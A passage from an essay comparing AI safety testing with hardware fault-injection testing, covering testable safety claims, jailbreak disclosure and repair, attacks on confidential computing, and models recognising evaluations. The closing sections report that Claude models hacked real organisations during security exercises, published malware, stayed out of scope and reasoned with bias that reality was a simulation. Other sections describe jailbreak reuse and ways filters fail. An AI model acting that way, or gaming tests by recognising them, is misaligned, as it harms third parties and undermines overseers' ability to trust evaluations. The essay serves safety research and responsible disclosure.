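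The objection does not apply to all red-teaming. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that much of it is meant to discover unexpected problems rather than measure anything. A team that finds a serious flaw has done something useful even if it cannot say how common such flaws are. The risk of theatre is greatest when a team finds nothing and the company presents this as proof of safety. A company can reduce the risk by announcing before the test which results would delay the release, and by publishing the outcome whatever it is.

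### Wording a claim so that someone can test it

OpenAI's statement that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" leaves open how much risk is acceptable and from whom. A testable claim has to specify the attacker, the budget, the outcome and the time. An invented example might read:

> Between 1 January and 30 June, an attacker with ordinary customer accounts and no inside knowledge, who spends up to 200 hours of expert work and $10,000, will not find one reusable method that gets specific, correct answers to 54 of these 72 requests.

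Each part prevents a different excuse. Without a description of the attacker, a developer could dismiss any successful tester as unusually skilled or well informed. Herley cites "a sufficiently motivated attacker" as a condition so vague that nobody can show it was met. With a stated budget, a developer can make an honest claim about a defence that a government with unlimited money would break. Testers must also spend the full budget before they report that the defence held.

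The outcome needs a list of requests, which the developer can give to testers in confidence, and a named group of specialists to judge the answers. It also needs a claim about usefulness, for example that the service will refuse fewer than 1 per cent of a stated sample of harmless requests. Otherwise the developer could keep its promise by blocking every request.

The time limit matters because, as Herley notes, nobody can refute a prediction that something will happen eventually. The limit can also reflect how people use the product. ENISA's text gives the example of a card whose keys the operator cancels within days of a reported loss, so an attack that takes a week to extract them is of no use to the thief. If the same card held a key shared by the whole system, an attack could be worth a year's work.

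A precise claim can still be too weak. A defence that withstands a $10,000 attack is inadequate if the people it is meant to stop would readily spend $100,000, so the developer also has to justify the figures it chose. But outsiders can dispute a stated figure and test whether the defence meets it.

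## Changing targets, repair and publication

A claim about an AI service also needs dates because the service may change. An RP2350 chip does not change after manufacture, and Raspberry Pi prints the version on each one. Anyone who doubts a result about the A2 version can repeat the experiment on an A2 board years later.

An AI developer can change a model or a filter overnight without announcing it. Anthropic writes that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 "might change over time", and it had already changed them once by then. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company released the model on 9 June, suspended it three days later after a report of a jailbreak, and brought it back on 1 July with a new classifier. The name stayed the same, so a reader who sees a test result for "Claude Fable 5" needs to know the date of the test.

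### Repeating a test on a moving target

Suppose a jailbreak succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts in May and in 10 of 100 in August. The difference is 20 percentage points. Its standard error, roughly the size of difference that chance alone would produce, is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 100 + 0.1 × 0.9 / 100) ≈ 5.5 percentage points.

If an attack on an AI system works in May and fails in August, something has probably changed, but an outsider can't tell whether the developer retrained the model, adjusted a filter or put the tester's account under stricter limits. The failure doesn't show that the May result was wrong, because the developer may have fixed the problem since. Chip researchers who can't repeat an attack on the same version of a chip do have reason to doubt the original experiment.

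Many developers let business customers request a fixed version of a model. This preserves the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, but not necessarily the filters, account rules or monitoring around them. Fable 5 and Anthropic's more restricted Mythos 5, for example, have the same underlying model but very different safeguards, so a test result for one would be a poor guide to the other. Developers also retire old versions, after which outsiders cannot repeat tests on them.

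Even when everything is held constant, a model's answers usually vary from one run to the next, so testers can hope to reproduce only a success rate. Chip testers have the same difficulty with glitches that work only some of the time.

Testers can compare an old and a new safeguard properly if the developer keeps both. Anthropic let researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, test Fable 5's safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, the researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", but its announcement gives no figures for either version. Anthropic has also promised to let the government test the safeguards it builds after significant jailbreaks. Independent researchers would benefit from the same arrangement, or at least from a version number for the filters.

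Nobody can repeat a full set of attacks after every small change, so developers and testers need to agree on which changes matter. A retrained model or filter calls for new adaptive attacks, because it may have weaknesses that the old one lacked. A new ability, such as browsing the web, or a decision to open a restricted product to the public also calls for new adaptive attacks. If the developer only makes a filter stricter, it may be enough to replay known attacks and recount the harmless requests it blocks.

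A new kind of attack can also justify retesting an unchanged product. Ledger's team used a laser to break the A4 version of the RP2350, which had not changed. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes FAR.AI's ranking as a "living" resource. That is sensible for targets like these, but the ranking stays current only if the team keeps testing.

### How quickly developers can repair a break

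Raspberry Pi announced the first RP2350 breaks in January 2025 and released the corrected chip in July, about six months later. Anthropic took at most 19 days to repair Fable 5 and return it to the public.

Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify flaws in software despite its safeguards. In one instance the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. The US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the service for everyone.

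Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases. It spent some of the 19 days reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, so the engineering may have taken less time. Once a new filter is ready, a developer can switch it on for all users within a day. Anthropic says it will now begin deploying preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity.

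Anthropic responded quickly, but it acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. It doesn't say how many more. The company also disputes that the jailbreak was dangerous. In its tests, less capable models found the same flaws, and even its small Haiku 4.5 could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the new filter obstructs programmers more while blocking something attackers can easily get elsewhere. The 99 per cent figure applies only to the technique in the report. An attacker who varied the technique might do better, as attackers did against the research defences that Nasr's team broke.

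Fast repair also depends on the developer acting. In *Security Stress Test*, published on 11 May 2026, FAR.AI examined DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro, a Chinese open model. The model refused every undisguised harmful request, but each of three jailbreaks worked at least 98 per cent of the time in every field.

One of the three jailbreaks had been circulating on social media since the previous model, DeepSeek‑V3.2. The testers used it unchanged on V4‑Pro, and it worked every time. They estimated the effort at about 15 minutes. The jailbroken model was still nearly as good at biology, chemistry and coding as it was without a jailbreak.

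FAR.AI connects this failure with the release of the model's weights, which nobody can patch once people have downloaded them. That explains only part of the failure, because the team ran all its attacks through DeepSeek's own API, where the company could have added a filter to block the old jailbreak at any time. Replaying published jailbreaks before the release would have exposed the problem in a quarter of an hour. Passing a fixed list of old attacks is weak evidence that a defence is strong, but running the list is a quick way to catch known weaknesses.

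People who have downloaded the weights are in much the same position as customers with an A2 chip. DeepSeek can publish a better model, but it cannot change the copies on other people's computers. A company that hosts the model can add its own filter, but someone who wants to misuse the model will not add one.

Attacks are easier to repeat on released model weights than on chips already sold. Each RP2350 costs money, and an attacker has to work on each one physically, whereas copies of a model cost almost nothing and the same jailbreak works on all of them. The developer no longer controls the released weights, so it can't repair them, but for the same reason they are the best thing an AI tester can study. Anyone can run the identical file years later and check an old result, as with an A2 chip.

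### Arguments for and against publishing the method

Raspberry Pi described each break when it announced the results. That was less risky than publishing a working jailbreak, which a reader can often copy into a chatbot in seconds without special equipment or skill.

In the ethics statement of their paper on the twelve defences, Nasr and colleagues argue for openness. They accept that someone could misuse their automated attack, but they consider withholding their work more dangerous, because developers without good public testing tools would go on deploying defences that only appear to work. In their view, researchers have to publish both findings and methods to raise the standard of testing.

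Their own results support the argument, since most of the twelve defences had looked nearly perfect until someone attacked them properly. But the argument supports publishing a general testing method more than it supports publishing a finished jailbreak. Other researchers need to know how the search attack works to test new defences with it, but they rarely need a text that reliably makes a particular commercial model explain how to build a weapon.

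The case for withholding such a text is that criminals and terrorists would use it before the developer could respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking. Rich Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks to developers, and Adam Gleave is the chief executive of FAR.AI. They want developers to receive and fix jailbreaks first and, once it is safe, the public to learn that the jailbreaks existed.

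How the two sides balance depends largely on how fast the developer acts. Suppose that ten attackers already know a jailbreak and that publishing it would raise the number to 1,000. Multiplying the number of attackers by the days on which the jailbreak works gives a crude measure of exposure:

- If the finder publishes at once and the developer needs three days to fix it, the exposure is 1,000 × 3 = 3,000 attacker-days.
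- If the finder reports it privately and the developer fixes it in 30 days, the exposure is 10 × 30 = 300.
- If the finder reports it privately and the developer ignores it for a year, the exposure is 10 × 365 = 3,650.

These numbers are invented, but they show why people who find flaws want to set the developer a deadline. Reporting privately is by far the best option if the developer responds, but can be worse than publishing immediately if it doesn't. When a model's weights have been released, there is no repair to wait for, so publishing a working jailbreak adds attackers for as long as people use the model.

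In a comment below Raspberry Pi's announcement of the contest results, a reader asked whether the company's approach publicised ways to attack its product. Eben Upton, who runs Raspberry Pi, agreed that it did and added that "the optimum strategy may vary over time" as more devices with critical weaknesses come into use. Raspberry Pi had run its challenge early so that it could fix the chip before many secure products depended on it. The only policy Upton rejected outright was reassuring customers about a weakness that attackers already know.

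His reasoning applies most directly to open models, because each download adds another vulnerable copy. An AI service may have millions of users from its first day, but the developer can protect them all at once, so the number of users matters less than whether the developer has made the repair.

Secrecy also protects people only while nobody else finds the same weakness. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Bachmeyer, 2026), a message to a mailing list on open-source security, argues that software flaws found with public AI models should be treated as already public. Several groups using such models had reported the same flaw while the first report was still confidential. Bachmeyer was writing about ordinary software, but easy jailbreaks raise the same problem. FAR.AI found that dozens of random combinations of known tricks work on Grok 4.5, so keeping one of them secret achieves little.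 Secrecy is more useful for a jailbreak that took a specialist months to find.

### Private reports with a deadline

In software security, the established compromise is that whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately and may publish it after the maker has had a limited time to repair it. Since 1988 CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has taken in reports and arranged repairs when a flaw affects several companies.

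Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 2026, adapts this practice to AI. Transluce tells the developer first and generally waits no more than 60 days before publishing, unless the two agree on a longer period and the developer is making a real effort. Transluce may also warn other developers whose systems could have the same weakness. These rules cover universal jailbreaks and other severe weaknesses that have a feasible technical fix. For problems such as flattery or deception, which may have no quick fix, Transluce decides case by case whether advance notice would help.

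Transluce may withhold details that would mainly help attackers, especially when the flaw is in an open model. It may also withhold some of its attack texts to check a repair later. A developer who knows every attack text can block those texts without fixing the underlying weakness, so testing with the withheld ones gives a fairer result. Confidentiality agreements can override the policy, including when Transluce works inside a company.

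FAR.AI tells developers about flaws they can patch, and tells the wider community about flaws that are unpatched or cannot be patched. Its report on DeepSeek followed this rule. Buyers and governments need to know that an open model's safeguards are easy to defeat. They can learn this from the success rates and the time each attack took, without seeing the exact wording of the attacks.

### Where researchers can report a jailbreak

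Many researchers who find a jailbreak have nobody suitable to tell. In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a definite way to report jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

Both companies run bounty programmes that pay people for finding jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To take part, a researcher has to be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The company then grades the jailbreak against criteria the researcher cannot see. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from disclosing jailbreaks without its consent, "even resolved ones". It is unclear whether a participant may warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

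Anthropic's channel for reporting cyberattack jailbreaks in Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can report a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic does not pay for reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to the pressure on Anthropic after the suspension in June. The suspension had exposed the lack of an agreed procedure, and Anthropic complained at the time that the government had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak.

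Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google says these problems need long-term work and directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. Those buttons let a user object to an answer but not explain the method that produced it. SpaceXAI gives an email address, which Barton-Cooper used in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. He included redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon and received only an automatic reply.

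These accounts come from two people with a stake in better reporting channels, and Gleave's organisation also sells or provides testing to developers. But a broader survey, *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025), found a similar gap among smaller companies. It classed 16 per cent of vendors as proactive, meaning they specified which AI problems they would accept reports about. Another 44 per cent did not mention AI in their policies, and 39 per cent rejected AI reports or had no way to receive any.

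Some companies may deliberately leave reports unacknowledged so that there is less of a written record. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned that a written record of a risk could later help someone sue the developer for negligence.

### One report for several developers

A jailbreak often works on more than one company's model, so reporting it to a single developer leaves users of the other models exposed. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) called for a standard report form and a central body to pass reports to everyone affected.

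Shayne Longpre and others have since built part of this. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and designed an open-source tool that turns one submission into a report for many recipients (*FLARE-AI*, 2026). *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that telling a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more. The new form has six required fields. When it launched in July, it was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

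Developers also exchange information with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, and the forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that they have shared security flaws and collections of jailbreaks. The exchange is confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the companies share or how quickly they act on it.

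Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house that would grade jailbreaks by one published standard, notify all affected developers at once, and set a deadline after which the finder could publish. It would also publish how long each developer takes to repair its models. Without such figures, any comparison of repair times rests on a few well-known cases like Fable 5.

### Publishing the verdict without the method

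Finders can also announce that a defence has failed and keep the method secret indefinitely. In the most prominent example, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced on 5 December 2026, after telling the US government, that while testing unreleased models each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

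The companies describe such testing as best practice, because cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". Normally, though, other cryptographers can check the attempts. Anthropic followed that custom in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened form of AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, but the December findings do concern cryptography in use, and that is when Upton expected the best policy to change.

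Outsiders have some support for the secret verdict. Two days before the joint statement, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. The agency has the expertise to judge the finding and no product to sell, but the public cannot check its judgement.

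The verdict was useful even without the method, because people could act on it. Standards without the weaknesses already exist, and both companies brought their own switch forward to the first half of 2027. Customers could do much less with an announcement that somebody had jailbroken an unnamed chatbot, and GAO's anonymous results have the same drawback.

Saying so little also caused confusion. Anthropic had published unrelated research on newer cryptography the same week, and the US National Security Agency (NSA)'s first warning did not make clear whether it referred to that work. Three US agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", while the NSA urged the most sensitive networks to speed up their move at once. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings rattled the markets.

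A finder can sometimes prove a break without explaining it. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that a complete attack like the one on HAWK is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. To keep the code secret, the finder could ask an independent expert for a fresh key and return a forged signature. Raspberry Pi's contest used the same idea when it sent each entrant a board with a new secret. An attack that only makes a cipher somewhat easier to break is harder to demonstrate this way.

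The same procedure could work for jailbreaks. An independent reviewer would choose new harmful requests, and the finder would return the model's answers without revealing the jailbreak. The reviewer would need to watch the answers arrive from the real service, since the finder could otherwise write them or get them from another model. The developer would still see the jailbreak in its own records, which would help it make a repair but could also let it block the jailbreak before the reviewer had finished.

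## Which AI safety measures suit this test

Cryptography suits outside testing unusually well because a recovered key or a forged signature is hard to dispute. AI safety measures vary much more in how well they suit it. Chip-style testing fits a measure best when its maker has said what it should withstand, testers can create those conditions themselves, and the measure works the same way in a test as in ordinary use. The table ranks four kinds of measure by these criteria.

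| Fit | Measure | What threatens it in real use | Main obstacle to testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Hardware protection | Someone with access to the machine | Makers exclude physical attacks from their claims |
| Good | Permission limits and filters | Users, or strangers who plant instructions | Nobody can list every disguise |
| Partial | Response to a failed part | Breakdowns, or an attacker who disables a part | Only the developer can switch parts off |
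| Worst | The model's own conduct | The model's own errors and tendencies | The model may recognise the test |

### Hardware that protects AI models

Some AI safety measures are features of chips, so hardware researchers can test them with the methods they already use. The main example is confidential computing, in which a processor keeps a program and its data encrypted in memory so that even the people who run the machine should be unable to read them. The processor can also sign an attestation, a statement that it ran the program the customer asked for. A developer could use the encryption to run a model on rented computers without exposing its weights, and an auditor could use the attestation to check which model a company is running.

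In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on this protection. They placed a small device between a memory module and its slot and recorded the traffic. SC Media reports that the attack exploits the deterministic encryption on Intel and AMD chips, which encrypts the same data in the same place identically every time. An eavesdropper can gradually build a dictionary that translates encrypted data back into plain data. This works only for data with few possible values. A single secret bit needs two entries, while a random 128-bit number would need 2^128.

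The researchers extracted secret keys, including in some cases the attestation keys of fully updated machines, according to The Hacker News (2025). Anyone who holds an attestation key can sign a false attestation. The researchers showed that an attacker could then run AI work with no protection while NVIDIA's check on its graphics processors still passed.

TEE.fail is a side-channel attack rather than fault injection, because the device only observes the machine. But the test has the same structure. The researchers owned the machine, the product was supposed to keep a definite secret, and extracting the key proved that the product had failed. Particle News says the device costs under $1,000 and that the researchers reported no criminal use of the attack. An attacker also has to control the machine's operating system and access its memory. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure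 Enclaves* (2025) says the attack takes three minutes.

It is less clear that the attack broke a promise. Intel (2025) replied that the research did not change its earlier statement that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD reportedly takes the same position, and neither company plans a fix. I found no statement from NVIDIA.

Excluding physical attacks can be reasonable for a customer who trusts the data centre's staff and guards. It is harder to accept for the weights of a leading AI model, because an intelligence service might want them and could bribe a technician. A developer that relies on confidential computing to protect its weights should either have it tested against physical attacks or acknowledge that the protection depends on the data centre's security.

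Governments and researchers have also discussed chip features that would verify where an exported AI chip is or what its owner uses it for. The person most likely to cheat is the owner, who can keep the chip in a laboratory for months, so a security promise that excluded physical attacks would exclude the main threat. These features rank high for how well researchers could test them, because it would be easy to give an outside team a chip and have them try to make it report a false location. No published test of this kind has turned up, so nobody can yet say how well the features work.

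Faults in memory can also damage an AI model directly. *GPUHammer* (2025) describes the first Rowhammer attack on NVIDIA graphics processors with GDDR6 memory. By flipping bits in that memory, the researchers cut the accuracy of machine-learning models by up to 80 per cent. A single flipped bit can matter a great deal because some of the bits that store a model's weight set the number's scale. In a common 16-bit format, changing the most significant of these from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^16, so 0.5 becomes 32,768.

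Because Rowhammer needs only software, a maker could not dismiss it as a physical attack. The classifiers that filter an AI service are machine-learning models, so such a fault could in principle impair that safeguard. *GPUHammer* demonstrated a loss of accuracy but no attack on a working safety filter.

### Filters and permission limits

Much like chip defences, filters and permission limits have a definite job and face attackers from outside. Permission limits suit this kind of testing better than filters do, because a single forbidden action disproves the designer's claim, while nobody can list every disguise a filter should detect. Testing filters has still been worthwhile, since adaptive attacks defeated most of the published ones and low-effort combinations of known tricks defeated some commercial services.

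Developers can also replay recorded attacks through a filter. Anthropic did this after several incidents in which its models, running without their usual filters during security tests, attacked real systems. The classifiers for Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 would have stopped all three incidents the company replayed. They reacted within the first 7,000 tokens (word pieces), probably because the instructions openly described a hacking exercise.

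That was an easy case, so Anthropic also scored the models' actions without the instructions. Each classifier flagged more than 40 per cent of the turns in each incident, and a single flagged turn is enough to end a session. The company also tried auto mode, a check in its programming tool Claude Code that allows or denies each action an agent proposes. Auto mode would have denied 66, 55 and 7 per cent of the actions in the three incidents.

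A recording cannot show what a model would have done after the first denial, so Anthropic let the models continue from that point in a small number of runs. Claude Mythos 5 often tried something similar, and auto mode denied that too. The replays probably overstate how well the filters work, because the attacks weren't written to get past a filter and Anthropic was testing its own products. But a developer can still use a recording to compare two versions of a filter on identical material.

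Testing has also improved the monitoring of AI agents. One developer invited outsiders to test its monitoring system, then addressed the gaps they found.

### Making a part fail on purpose

Fault injection in its older sense, as a test of reliability, instead shows what the rest of the system does when a safeguard fails. A well-designed railway signal, for example, shows red when someone cuts its wire.

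*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that engineers inject faults deliberately because many failures are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to study in live use, while a deliberate fault is controllable and repeatable. Netflix became known for doing this to its own working service with tools called the Simian Army. The practice is now called chaos engineering, and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies it to AI agents.

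A tester might crash an AI service's output filter or delay the filter's reply. The service can then withhold the answer, which annoys customers, or send it unchecked, which helps an attacker. The tester can easily tell which happened, because nobody has to judge whether the answer is harmful. But outsiders normally cannot crash the filter.

Switching off one safeguard also lets testers measure the next one more precisely. Suppose a filter stops 99 per cent of 1,000 attacks. Only ten reach the monitoring system, and if it catches nine of them, its true detection rate could be from about 55 per cent to almost 100. With the filter off, all 1,000 reach the monitoring system, and if it catches 900, the rate is 90 per cent, give or take about two points. Testers would still have to look separately at the ten attacks that got past the filter, since a disguise that defeats one layer may defeat the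 other too.

Several studies from 2026 inject faults into AI agents, mostly to see whether the agents can still do their work. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a tool that can delay a model's response or report that a program is not installed. The tool marks the affected step in the log so researchers can trace the consequences from one agent to the next. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) injects late replies, wrong content and badly formatted data, and concludes that size alone does not make a model more fault-tolerant.

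*AgentCheck* (2026) shows which faults cause the most trouble. Its software intercepts and alters what tools send back to an agent. The researchers tried twelve kinds of fault, four in each of three groups, and scored each kind out of ten. The table gives the total score for each group.

| Agent's model | Failed tools (of 40) | Bad data (of 40) | Security faults (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (same totals in two set-ups) | 40 | 19 | 37 |
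| DeepSeek | 39 | 29 | 37 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 | 35 |
| Llama | 26 | 13 | 38 |

Across all five set-ups, the agents passed 92 per cent of the tests with failed tools and 48 per cent of those with bad data. A likely reason is that a broken tool produces an error message, which an agent can act on, while a wrong figure looks like any other. Moro's first defence also let corrupted numbers through.

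The same distinction probably applies to safeguards. If a filter crashes, the service can detect the missing reply, but a filter that wrongly returns "harmless" appears to be working normally. A developer that injects faults into its own safeguards should therefore try false verdicts as well as crashes.

This kind of measure ranks below filters because the published studies test agents doing tasks rather than the layers that keep an AI service safe. It could otherwise rank higher, since the method is mature and the results are usually clear.

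### Models that recognise a test

Some safety measures depend entirely on how the model behaves, such as training it to stay within its instructions or to stop when it lacks permission. Chip-style fault injection suits these measures least because a model, unlike a chip, can recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness).

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well twelve models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real conversations and work sessions, then asked each model up to five questions about where each record came from. The score for a record is

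P(eval) = number of "test" answers / number of questions.

If a model answers "test" to four out of five questions, the record scores 0.8. The researchers calculated how often a model gave a randomly chosen test a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect recognition would give 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest within each of the three commercial families.

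These figures probably overstate what models notice in practice, because the researchers asked them outright. They could also be too low, since a model might conceal what it recognises. The answers also depended partly on which model had produced the record. Every judging model, whichever company had made it, tended to take sessions by Claude models for real use. Li and colleagues attribute about 11 per cent of the variation in scores for real sessions to this effect, and they correct for only part of it.

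A model may also recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Sheshadri and colleagues, who compared how readily 25 models comply with requests in different apparent settings. Only five showed a gap of more than 1 per cent. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models behave much the same whether or not they mention being tested.

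Other evidence suggests a larger effect. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* found signals inside several open models that correspond to recognising a test. Strengthening or weakening these signals significantly changed how safely the models behaved, though the changes differed between models. Anthropic looks for similar signals in its own models. Its audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked them to a concrete choice by the model in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models.

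*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company doesn't report whether those choices made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because a reader who knows only that recognition affected 43 per cent of transcripts cannot correct the audit's other results.

A simple example shows how much the correction could matter. Suppose a model does something harmful in 5 per cent of real tasks of a certain kind, but recognises 90 per cent of tests and behaves perfectly in those. The rate that testers measure is

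0.1 × 5 per cent = 0.5 per cent.

The chance of seeing no harmful action in 100 test runs is 0.995^100, or about 61 per cent. If the model did not recognise the tests, it would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. A clean result is therefore weak evidence about this model, although it would have been strong evidence about a chip.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) met this problem when it tested whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way. Claude Mythos Preview did so 7 per cent of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. The institute asks readers to interpret the results cautiously, partly because models increasingly recognise tests. Opus 4.7 may behave better than Mythos Preview, or it may be better at recognising this kind of test.

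*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists three main remedies: making tests resemble real use, keeping information about tests out of the training data, and suppressing the model's internal recognition that it is being tested. The last remedy needs white-box access. Li and colleagues recommend that developers at least publish recognition scores next to their safety results, so that readers can see which passes deserve less weight.

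### When the simulation was real

Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat the real world as a test. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security exercises, all built by the same outside partner. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The usual filters were off, as is normal in such exercises. The incidents were in effect unplanned component-failure tests, with the model's own conduct as the main remaining layer of protection.

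In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real.

In July Anthropic had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to have mistaken real targets for simulated ones. It later withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said about themselves. Several kinds of evidence changed its view of Mythos 5:

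- Researchers restarted the model from chosen points in the record after editing the evidence in front of it. Making the surroundings look more real hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- They showed individual pieces of that evidence to fresh copies of the model, without the rest of the exercise. The copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real.
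- Measurements of the model's internal activity weakly suggested that it was sometimes less certain than its written reasoning.

Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. The other models made different mistakes. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real, concluded that it was a complete replica, and stopped once it realised its mistake. Stopping may have been luck, since the model did so in only about 5.5 per cent of reruns from the same point. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. The model attacked much less often when researchers added signs that it had no permission.

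Anthropic's tests before release had shown no sign of misconduct this serious. The company had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality, so the failure occurred in a situation the testers had not thought of.

A decision during training shows the same weakness. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them partly on impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The version without those tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake. On a later test designed specifically to measure biased reasoning, scored from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), the released model averaged about 4.1, while a version trained with a wider range of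 such tasks averaged about 2.8.

Anthropic has since recreated parts of the incidents in simulation. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs, compared with 31 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. An automated tester was trying to provoke such actions, so the rates in ordinary use should be lower. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning treated at least part of the situation as fake. It was right this time, so it is hard to say how the same model would behave among real people.

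An investigation of a separate incident weakens the case for dismissing these failures on the ground that the models knew nobody would be hurt. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of an exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access.

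*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated that exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. The researchers recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

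That seems right, because Mythos 5 had used the same reasoning on the real internet. It also means that, although a failed test of a model's conduct still reveals a problem, a pass may show only that the model recognised the test or that the testers never tried the situation that matters. Anthropic became less confident after the incidents. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as low, up from very low.

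Records of what models did when their conduct was not being deliberately tested can supply some of the missing evidence. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. It missed the fourth because the search left out a set of exercises that also had internet access. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of an internet connection and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan, which turned up all four incidents and no others of similar severity. METR, which is investigating independently, may examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who are allowed to share confidential information with it.
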